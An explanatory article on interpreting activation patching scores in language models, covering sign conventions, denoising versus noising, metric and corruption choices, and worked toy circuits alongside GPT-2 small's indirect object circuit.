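# Reading the sign and size of activation patching scores

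## What a patching score measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network matter for a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves its internal values, or activations. They then run it on a second input, replace one of the values with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves, which is the patching score. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation, or causal mediation analysis. Most of the work concerns language models.

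### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a raw score, called a logit, for every token in their vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Paris" is 3 higher than the logit of "Rome", "Paris" is about twenty times as probable (e³ ≈ 20), whatever the other logits are.

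The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. At first this vector encodes only the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds to it through two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP layers, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and earlier ones (it "attends" to them), gathers information mostly from those with high weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. It computes the weights by matching a query from the current position against a key from each position it can attend to. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, blocks of simple artificial neurons) work on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used very often in this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

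After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are very nearly a sum too. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the rescaling factor is held fixed, the logits are linear in the layers' outputs, so each layer adds to or subtracts from them. We can therefore ask how much one head contributes to an answer, and whether that contribution is positive or negative.

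### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with prompts about two landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter saves its activations.
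2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model again processes "The Colosseum is in", but when the computation reaches the chosen component, the experimenter overwrites its activation with the one from the clean run. Everything later in the network then runs as usual.

If the third run gives "Paris" where the second gave "Rome", the component carries something that matters for the answer. Usually the output is somewhere in between. To compare components, the experimenter repeats the third run for each one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues note in *AtP* (2024) that the compute this requires grows linearly with the number of components. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, replaces the repeated runs with a gradient-based estimate.

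The two prompts deliberately differ only in the landmark. *How to think about activation patching* describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many of them active on any one input. A component that detects that the text is English has much the same activation in both runs, so swapping that activation changes almost nothing. A component that scores near zero may therefore still be active, processing something the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how the choice of the other prompt affects the result. When the run being patched uses "The Colosseum is in", activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, while activations from "The Louvre is in" locate where it handles the landmark.

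Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run, and noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. They warn that neither result implies the other. This is partly because the clean value of a component late in the network already reflects clean versions of everything before it, so denoising that component can restore the answer even though several earlier components were just as necessary.

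### Formulas and signs

Write r for the clean answer ("Paris") and r′ for the corrupted one ("Rome"). Three metrics are common:

- The probability of the clean answer, P(r).
- The logit difference, LD = logit(r) − logit(r′).
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a run's output from the clean run's output, D = Σ P_clean(t) · log[P_clean(t) / P(t)], summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the two outputs match and grows as they part.

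Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the logit difference suits the architecture best because a component that adds to the residual stream also adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, and because anything that raises the logits of both candidate answers equally does not change it.

The middle column below gives Zhang and Nanda's definition of the effect of denoising. For KL divergence, the subtraction is reversed because a smaller value means a better recovery. For noising, the patched run must be compared with the clean run.

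| Metric | Effect of denoising | Effect of noising |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(r) patched − P(r) corrupted | P(r) clean − P(r) patched |
| Logit difference | LD patched − LD corrupted | LD clean − LD patched |
| KL divergence | D corrupted − D patched | D patched (D clean is zero) |

KL divergence is never negative, so the bottom right entry cannot be negative either, whatever the component does.

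The normalised effect divides the effect by the gap between the two unpatched runs. For the logit difference and denoising:

normalised effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean logit difference. For noising, the numerator becomes LD clean − LD patched, and 1 means that the patch lowered the clean run's logit difference to the corrupted level. Most scores fall between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values outside that range.

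Researchers differ in the order in which they subtract. McGrath and colleagues subtract the original value from the patched one, so removing a helpful layer gives a negative number. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, subtract the patched value from the original, so removing the same layer gives a positive number. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, plot the change in logit difference and explain that heads with a large drop contribute positively. From here on, a positive effect means that the component's clean value moves the output towards the clean answer, whether the patch replaces a clean value with a corrupted one or the reverse.

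In a made-up example, the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a gap of 6. Denoising one head raises the corrupted run from −3 to −1.5, an effect of +1.5, or 0.25 when normalised by the gap. Noising the same head lowers the clean run from +3 to +2.4, a raw change of −0.6. The effect is +0.6 when measured as clean minus patched, or 0.10 after normalisation. A plot of raw changes would give this head opposite signs in the two experiments, even though its clean value pushed towards the clean answer in both.

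The convention fixes the sign, but the two scores still differ in size, 0.25 against 0.10. A sign convention could hardly remove that difference, because one patch puts a clean value among corrupted activations and the other puts a corrupted value among clean ones, so the later components receive different inputs in each case.

### The indirect object task

Much of what researchers know about patching comes from one simple grammatical task. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the indirect object's logit was higher than the subject's by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same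 model on this task. The difference probably comes from the scoring, since it is easier for the right name to score above one other name than above the whole vocabulary. In the 2022 experiments, the right name's mean probability was only 49%.

For their corrupted prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence templates but filled them with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no answer stands out. They arrived at a circuit, a subset of components that carries out the task, with 26 attention heads. (The abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* has 28.) The heads fall into seven classes:

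- Previous Token Heads copy information about a name to the token right after it.
- Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position.
- Induction Heads do the same job by another route, attending from the second "John" to the token after the first one, which the Previous Token Heads have marked.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence, where they change the queries of the Name Mover Heads so that these attend less to "John".
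- Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.
- Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup Name Mover Heads contribute little in the intact model but take over the copying when an experimenter disables the Name Mover Heads.

A Name Mover Head writes directly to the output, while an S-Inhibition Head, as described here, affects the output through other heads. A single patching score per head doesn't distinguish these two cases, so researchers split a component's effect into parts.

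### Total, direct and indirect effects

The split comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference between treated and untreated patients, including any difference due to aspirin. The natural direct effect is the effect of giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with the drug. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted his definition of the direct effect from Robins and Greenland, who had published it in 1992 as the "pure direct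 effect".

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the framework to language models in a study of gender bias. In one example, given "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They express the total effect of the edit as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure how much of the effect passes through a single neuron, they used activation patching, though not by that name. They left "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and measured the ratio again.

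Vig and colleagues call the result an indirect effect, because the input is the cause and the neuron is the go-between. McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause, and for them the very same kind of measurement is a total effect. A reader who moves between the two papers can easily get lost. The later usage is the more convenient one for comparing components, and it runs as follows:

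- The total effect of a component is the change in the output when its activation is replaced and all later components respond.
- The direct effect is the change when all later components stay fixed at their original values, so that the replacement reaches the logits only through the residual stream.
- The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its original value and the later components take the values they would have had after the replacement.

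Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect. McGrath and colleagues measure the direct effect by applying the model's final matrix to the component's output alone. Wang and colleagues use path patching, which sends a replaced activation down chosen routes only. Their version freezes the other heads but recomputes the MLP layers, so their "direct" effect includes anything that reaches the logits through an MLP, which a stricter definition would exclude.

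Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects of a change need not add up to its total effect. The total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. This reduces to a simple sum only in a linear system, where a reverse change always has an equal and opposite effect. In a linear network, denoising and noising would also have given the invented head above the same score, so the difference between its scores of 0.25 and 0.10 reflects non-linearity somewhere downstream. How much non-linearity to expect is an empirical question. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects came close to adding up to the total for gender bias.

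A component can have a large direct effect on the output and still have a small total effect. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues also found such self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model. After they replaced the output of an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers reversed roughly 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

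### From a score to a role

A patching score describes the outcome of one intervention, even when the metric, the prompts and the kind of effect are all specified. A component's role is what it computes and how that contributes to the behaviour, and establishing it takes other evidence. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find three heads with a large positive direct effect on the logit difference, but those scores did not show that the heads copy names. To establish that, they measured where the heads attend and found that, on average, 0.59 of the attention went to the indirect object. They also found that the more a head attends to a name, the more it writes in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They then simulated each head attending fully to a single name. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for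 an average head. They acknowledge that some of the corresponding checks are missing for the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads.

It is easy to misidentify a component's role even when its patching score is correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by the language model GPT-5, in which the S-Inhibition Heads "actively suppress" the subject's logit at the final position. According to Wang and colleagues, these heads redirect the attention of the Name Mover Heads, which then write to the output. Either mechanism would produce a positive patching effect, since in both cases the clean activation raises the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John". The evidence for redirected attention came from patching only the path from the S-Inhibition Heads into the Name Mover Heads' queries, which reduced the logit difference and moved the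 Name Mover Heads' attention back towards the first "John".

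## What arithmetic and small circuits show about sign and size

A patching score can be correct and still mislead. In several cases, a few lines of arithmetic on a small circuit are enough to show how.

### Gates and zero scores

A component that drives the output and takes input from two earlier components may need both inputs, like an AND gate, or either one, like an OR gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third type, the ADDER, which sums its inputs, and build all three in a one-layer transformer. Two attention heads each write 1, or 0 when ablated, and the next layer applies a function to their sum, x. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

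- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- ADDER: ReLU(x), with the second head writing 1.5 instead of 1

With both heads on, the outputs are 1, 1 and 2.5. With both off, all three are 0. If we treat "both on" as the clean run and "both off" as the corrupted run, the normalised effects are:

| Gate | Noising head 1 | Noising head 2 | Denoising head 1 | Denoising head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
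| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Noising finds both inputs to the AND gate because losing either one turns it off, while denoising finds neither because restoring one input still leaves the other missing. For the OR gate, denoising finds both inputs and noising finds neither. Only the ADDER's inputs get the same scores from both methods, and only their scores add up to 1.

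Automated searches for circuits have the same problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports testing three algorithms on an OR gate with both heads on. ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal makes little difference. It recovered one input, because the second head starts to matter once the first is removed. HISP, a gradient-based method, recovered neither. According to Chen and colleagues, the input that ACDC keeps depends on the order of the search.

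A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model doesn't use a component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result: a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and effects when ablated one at a time. For example, suppose a primary head writes s = 1, a backup writes ReLU(1 − s), a third head always writes 0, and the output is their sum. In the intact model, the backup and the third head both write 0, so removing either changes nothing. Removing the primary head changes nothing either, because the backup then writes 1. All three heads score zero, but if the primary head is already gone, removing the backup changes the output from 1 to 0.

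The OR gate pattern also holds for any number of redundant components. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that if each component carries enough of the difference between two inputs to flip a decision alone, patching any one of them flips it, although no single ablation does. (These ablations edit the weights rather than the activations.) Patching alone would show recovery that overshoots, while ablation alone would make the components look dispensable.

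Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put the difference between the two methods into one equation. If Y is the metric in each run:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = Y clean − Y denoised − Y noised + Y corrupted

The interaction is +1 for each input of the AND gate, −1 for each input of the OR gate and 0 for the ADDER. For the invented head that scored +1.5 when denoised and +0.6 when noised, it is −0.9. The paper proves that the interaction vanishes if the rest of the computation is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, over the range the four runs cover. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of how far the component's output moves between the prompts, how far everything that bypasses the component moves, and the maximum curvature of the function that turns both into the metric.

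AND gates also occur in trained models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, using unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. Noising ranked all nine Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction Heads among the top 26 of the 144 heads, while denoising ranked only one of them that high. No name repeats in the corrupted prompts, so restoring one of these heads alone doesn't give the later heads the input they need. A researcher who had only the denoising scores would have left out almost all of the first half of the circuit.

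### A head that cancels another

Signs are harder to read when one component responds to another. Suppose that on the clean prompt head A writes +3 to the logit difference, head B writes −0.7 times whatever A writes, and the rest of the model writes +1. On the corrupted prompt, all three contributions reverse sign. The logit difference is 3 − 2.1 + 1 = +1.9 on the clean prompt and −1.9 on the corrupted one, a gap of 3.8.

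Denoising A in the corrupted run makes it write +3. This moves B from +2.1 to −2.1, while the rest stays at −1. The logit difference rises from −1.9 to −0.1, a total effect of +1.8. If we hold B at +2.1 instead, the logit difference rises to +4.1, so A's direct effect is +6. Denoising B alone lowers the logit difference from −1.9 to −6.1, an effect of −4.2. The table shows normalised effects in brackets.

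| Part | Clean output | Corrupted output | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | +6 (1.58) | +1.8 (0.47) |
| B | −2.1 | +2.1 | −4.2 (−1.11) | −4.2 (−1.11) |
| Rest | +1 | −1 | +2 (0.53) | +2 (0.53) |
| Sum | +1.9 | −1.9 | +3.8 (1.00) | −0.4 (−0.11) |

The direct effects add up to exactly 1, but the total effects add up to −0.11 because B's response appears twice in that sum, once in A's score and once in B's own. Patching A and B together gives +1.8, the same as patching A alone. None of this comes from non-linearity, because the whole circuit is linear.

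B cancels 70% of A's output, whether that output is positive or negative, so B would help correct a mistake by A. On the corrupted prompt, for example, B writes +2.1, which favours the clean answer. B's score of −1.11 could be misread as showing that B opposes the correct answer by more than the whole gap between the prompts.

A's total effect is also ambiguous. A head that wrote +0.9 and −0.9 on the two prompts, with no other head reading it, would also score 0.47 with the same gap of 3.8. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about two other structures, one in which A affects the output only through B, and one in which A acts directly while B amplifies or cancels its effect. Ordinary patching doesn't distinguish these structures, but path patching can. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a simpler check. It measures the direct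 effect by swapping the component's output only at the end of the residual stream, then subtracts that from the total effect. For A, this leaves 1.8 − 6 = −4.2, which is the effect of B's reaction.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found units that behave much like B in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their clean value towards their value for the opposite statement, and measured what later units contributed at each step. In the invented circuit, B's contribution would rise in a straight line from −4.2 with A at its clean value, through 0 with A halfway, to +4.2 with A at its corrupted value. The measured contributions were close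 to straight lines too. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at the settings in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 52 opposed them in this way and 16 reinforced them. Those proportions probably don't carry over to whole models, since Ahmad and colleagues picked units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The study also covers only one task. Still, it shows that the sign of a unit's contribution can depend on the state of another component. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers pushed the core neurons from their clean values to well beyond the opposite ones. They argue that much of what looks like self-repair is the same constant opposition, which falls away when an ablation removes its target.

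### Damage that looks like support

The logit difference can rise because the correct answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's falls. Suppose a denoising patch lowers the correct answer's logit from 10 to 8 and the wrong answer's from 13 to 9. The logit difference goes from −3 to −1, an effect of +2, even though the correct answer's logit has fallen.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that damages the model by pushing its output towards uniform will lower the wrong answer's probability most. In the extreme case, the patch erases all preference between the two answers and the logit difference becomes 0. If the clean and corrupted runs have logit differences of +3 and −3, the normalised effect is 0.5, so a patch that destroyed all the model's information about the question would appear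 to restore half of the behaviour.

They advise checking the logits or log probabilities of the individual answers. Log probabilities are safer here, because a logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits, and whether the patch above did damage depends on the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the other tokens together carry as much weight as a single token with a logit of 12, which gives the correct answer a probability of 3.5% before the patch. If the patch leaves the other tokens' logits unchanged, that probability drops to 1.7%. If it also lowers each of them by 4, the probability rises to 21%, even though the two answers' logits are the same in both cases.

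A fall in the wrong answer's logit isn't always damage. The persona study, which uses four-option questions, notes that some components may support the right option by pushing down the others. Its first metric is whether the patch makes the correct option's logit the highest. This avoids counting a patch as a success when a wrong option still ranks first, but the metric is binary. When several components each contribute a little, it may credit only the one that happens to cross the threshold.

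### Equal logits, unequal probabilities

Probability brings a different distortion. Take two heads that each add 2 to the correct answer's logit and do not interact at all. In logits they are a perfect ADDER. The change in probability depends on where the answer starts:

| Starting probability | With one head restored (+2) | With both restored (+4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| 27% | 73% | 95% |
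| 98% | 99.7% | 99.96% |

The same head raises the answer's probability by 46 percentage points if it starts at 27%, but by less than 2 if it starts at 98%. A probability near zero has little room to fall, so a head that lowers it can barely change the score.

The metric can also make heads look like inputs to gates that the model doesn't contain. Starting from 27%, each head alone gains 46 points, but together they gain only 68, less than the sum of 92. The heads therefore look partly redundant, like inputs to an OR gate. Starting from 0.1%, each gains about 0.6 points alone and the two together gain 5.1, so they look dependent on each other, like inputs to an AND gate. The curvature in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' result includes the curvature of the metric, and in this example all of it comes from the softmax. A claim that two components are redundant or dependent on each other should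 therefore hold in logits before anyone attributes it to the network.

### Dividing by a small number

Normalisation makes scores comparable across prompts as long as the denominator is not close to zero. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examine this problem for faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that remains when everything outside a circuit is replaced. With several prompts, we can get a single percentage either by averaging the logit differences and then dividing, or by dividing for each prompt and then averaging.

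Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5.

- Ratio of means: (3 + 0.5) / (4 + 0.1) = 85%
- Mean of ratios: (75% + 500%) / 2 = 288%

The circuit did slightly worse than the model on one prompt and slightly better on the other, and the second figure comes almost entirely from the prompt where the model had hardly any preference. If the model's 0.1 became −0.1, a change too small to matter for most purposes, the ratio of means would move to 90%. The mean of ratios would become (75% − 500%) / 2, or about −213%.

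Miller and colleagues read a negative score as a sign that the circuit ranks the wrong answer above the right one, which is valid only if the full model ranks the right answer higher. In the altered example, the circuit ranks the right answer higher on both prompts, with differences of 3 and 0.5, but the full model gets one of them slightly wrong. The minus sign therefore comes from the denominator. The same can happen to the normalised effect of a single component when the clean and corrupted runs are nearly tied. Miller and colleagues mention individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so real data do contain such prompts.

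A score can exceed 100% even when the denominator isn't small. In the invented circuit with A and B, the full model's logit difference on the clean prompt is 1.9. Keeping only A and setting B and the rest to zero gives a logit difference of 3, which is a faithfulness of 158%. This "circuit" omits a part that helps and a part that hinders, and the score doesn't reveal either omission. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general problem as unsolved, noting that an analysis that finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may appear to have recovered the full behaviour. KL divergence penalises deviations in either direction, but it also measures changes unrelated to the task.

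### Missed causes and the case for additivity

The importance of the gate examples depends on how common such structures are. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that such structures are a weakness of the theory behind patching, which defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. The bottle would still break without either one of the throws, so neither counts as a cause. The same thing happens when one input to an OR gate is noised. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's is like a backup head and makes a difference only if somebody stops Suzy.

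Mueller's second point is that causes do not always chain together. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. Yet the boulder didn't cause the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it. The same happens in the circuit with A and B if B cancels all of A's output instead of 70%. A then has a direct effect of +6 and an effect of −6 through B, for a total of zero. A strongly affects B, and B strongly affects the output, but a sweep of total effects would miss A.

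A search that keeps only components with a large effect on the final output may not show what activates those components. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. Earlier researchers had found a feature (a direction in the model's activations with a recognisable meaning) in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but nothing in their circuit fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with this feature's activation as the metric. The new circuit had features for particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences after that. He advises keeping some of these local links, and injecting activations where a component is inactive as well as removing them where it is active.

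One objection is that rocks and bottles are all-or-nothing, whereas networks are continuous, so a redundant component would still have some small effect. Mueller replies that researchers usually apply a threshold to decide which components belong to the circuit, which brings the all-or-nothing problem back. If two neurons push a third onto the flat part of its activation curve, removing either one may well have an effect below the threshold. He concedes that several causes of the same effect in a network will often add up, so each can still be discovered. He also notes that researchers had found backups in large language models but had not yet shown the two-rocks case.

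Heimersheim and Nanda describe most patching effects as linear and additive in logits. Chen and colleagues offer some support. They searched GPT-2 small for connections using noising and denoising, then labelled those found only by noising AND, those found only by denoising OR, and those found by both ADDER. Across three tasks, the ADDER connections contributed most to the output. The labelling probably favours that result, since both searches are more likely to find a connection with a large effect.

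Comparing noising and denoising head by head is a more direct test. If a head's effect simply added to the effect of everything that bypasses it, both would give the same score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this nearly holds when the prompts are very similar. The two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task where the prompts differ in one word, and 0.919 on the indirect object task with the names swapped. The correlation fell to 0.509 with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. This explains why Vig and colleagues, who changed only one word in each prompt, found effects that nearly added up.

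With the unrelated names, even the sign can depend on the direction of the patch. Head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the three Name Mover Heads, scored +1.085 when denoised and −0.473 when noised. Someone who ran only the noising experiment would conclude that this head works against the task. Head 9 in the same layer had a positive score in both directions, but it was +2.575 when denoised and only +0.294 when noised.

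Additivity between a component and its bypass also doesn't justify adding scores across components. The circuit with A and B is linear throughout, yet its total effects sum to −0.11. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they were helping, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised.

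## Experiments that change the corrupted prompt or the metric

Repeating the same patch with a different corrupted prompt or metric shows how much the patching score depends on those choices. Zhang and Nanda did this systematically on five tasks, always by denoising.

| Task | Model | Prompts | Tokens that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall ("The Eiffel Tower is in") | GPT-2 XL, with checks on GPT-2 large and GPT-J | 145 pairs | The subject |
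| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 500 | The second "John" |
| Greater-than ("The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17") | GPT-2 small | 300 | The "45" |
| Comments on Python functions | A 4-layer model with attention heads only | 200 | The name of the next argument |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 200, less those the model got wrong | The two numbers |

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts in two ways. Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the embeddings (input vectors) of the chosen tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Token replacement swaps the chosen tokens for similar ones of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", which produces an ordinary prompt with its own answer. In the indirect object sentence, "Mary" replaces the second "John", which makes "John" the right answer. A noised prompt has no such answer,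 so to calculate the logit difference, they used the answer to the matching replacement prompt as the wrong answer.

For the indirect object task, "Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" counts a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. This threshold is relative, so a few very large scores can widen the spread enough that a head with a moderate score is no longer detected.

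### Noise against token replacement

In a factual recall experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effects in GPT-2 XL formed a clear peak around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared when they replaced tokens instead. Across several window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with token replacement, whichever metric they used.

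The pattern reversed on addition and subtraction, where token replacement gave peaks up to 4 times as sharp as noise did. On multiplication the two nearly matched, so no constant factor would convert one kind of score into the other. Zhang and Nanda don't go as far as calling the noise results inflated.

The next table lists the heads detected on the indirect object task. In papers on GPT-2, a head is written as layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

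| Corruption | Metric | Positive heads | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
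| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every head here belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but no row has more than 8 of the circuit's 26 heads. Two of the three Name Mover Heads, 9.6 and 10.0, are missing from all six rows.

Results varied more on the greater-than task. Heads 7.10 and 9.1 appeared with every combination of corruption and metric, but most other heads appeared with only some, and the noise results fit poorly with earlier, more detailed studies of the task. Under noise, head 6.1 had a negative effect on the logit difference and a positive one on probability and KL divergence. On the Python task, two heads passed the threshold every time, and in most cases they had the largest effects. The largest effects seem to persist when the method changes, while smaller ones may fall below the threshold or change sign.

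Heimersheim and Nanda add that the model can still give the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than in the original factual-recall experiments. Some papers still use noise, although Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that the method had fallen out of use. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models weigh their sources, adds noise at three standard deviations and averages over ten random draws. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) keeps only facts with sufficient margins in the clean and noised runs. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) cites Zhang and Nanda as a reason to avoid noise.

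A noise result is more convincing when another method gives the same result. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tracing with noise identified early MLP layers at the subject's last token in all four models. A gradient-based method identified the same location, and disabling MLP layers confirmed it.

### A helpful head with a negative score

Head 0.10 is a Duplicate Token Head, so it helps with the task by signalling that "John" occurs twice. With token replacement, it never passes the detection threshold. With noise, it is among the clearly negative heads on both probability and KL divergence, and its effect on the logit difference is also negative, though smaller. Anyone who saw only the noise results would conclude that this head works against the right answer.

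Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state it never encountered in training, where its components stop working normally. Head 0.10 is especially vulnerable because it is in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly. In the noised run, it largely stops attending to the first "John".

That explains why the head's clean and corrupted outputs differ, but not why the score is negative. Denoising restores the head's clean output, which signals that "John" has occurred twice and should help. It can hurt only if later components respond to that signal differently when the surrounding activations are noised.

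Zhang and Nanda made two measurements on later heads that bear on this:

- In clean runs, the Name Mover Heads give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the names exchanged. Under noise, the heads give 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John".
- Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Mover Heads, brings back the whole logit difference under token replacement, with a normalised effect of 1.04. Under noise, the same patch reaches only 0.49, and the attention of the Name Mover Heads stays disturbed.

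The divided attention is weak evidence by itself. Noise removes the information about which name occurs twice, and a model working normally might well divide its attention without that information. The second measurement is stronger evidence, because the clean S-Inhibition Heads supply the missing information and the Name Mover Heads still don't recover.

Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and say that the abnormal state may explain only part of the gap between the two methods. Both measurements come from one task in one small model. The measurements show that later heads behave oddly under noise, but not how the output of head 0.10 lowers the probability of "Mary".

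### Probability against logit difference

Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models retrieve facts in middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. To see whether the metric affects this conclusion, Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the sum by the total at the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the total effect is larger at the last subject token.

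| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The support for the last token ranges from strong to slightly negative, although the model and the facts are the same throughout.

The choice of metric can also change which layer appears to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda plot the results of one patching experiment in GPT-2 medium using several metrics. Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly while the probability jumps, then levels off after layer 18. The rank of the right answer changes around layer 15 and does not reflect the other changes.

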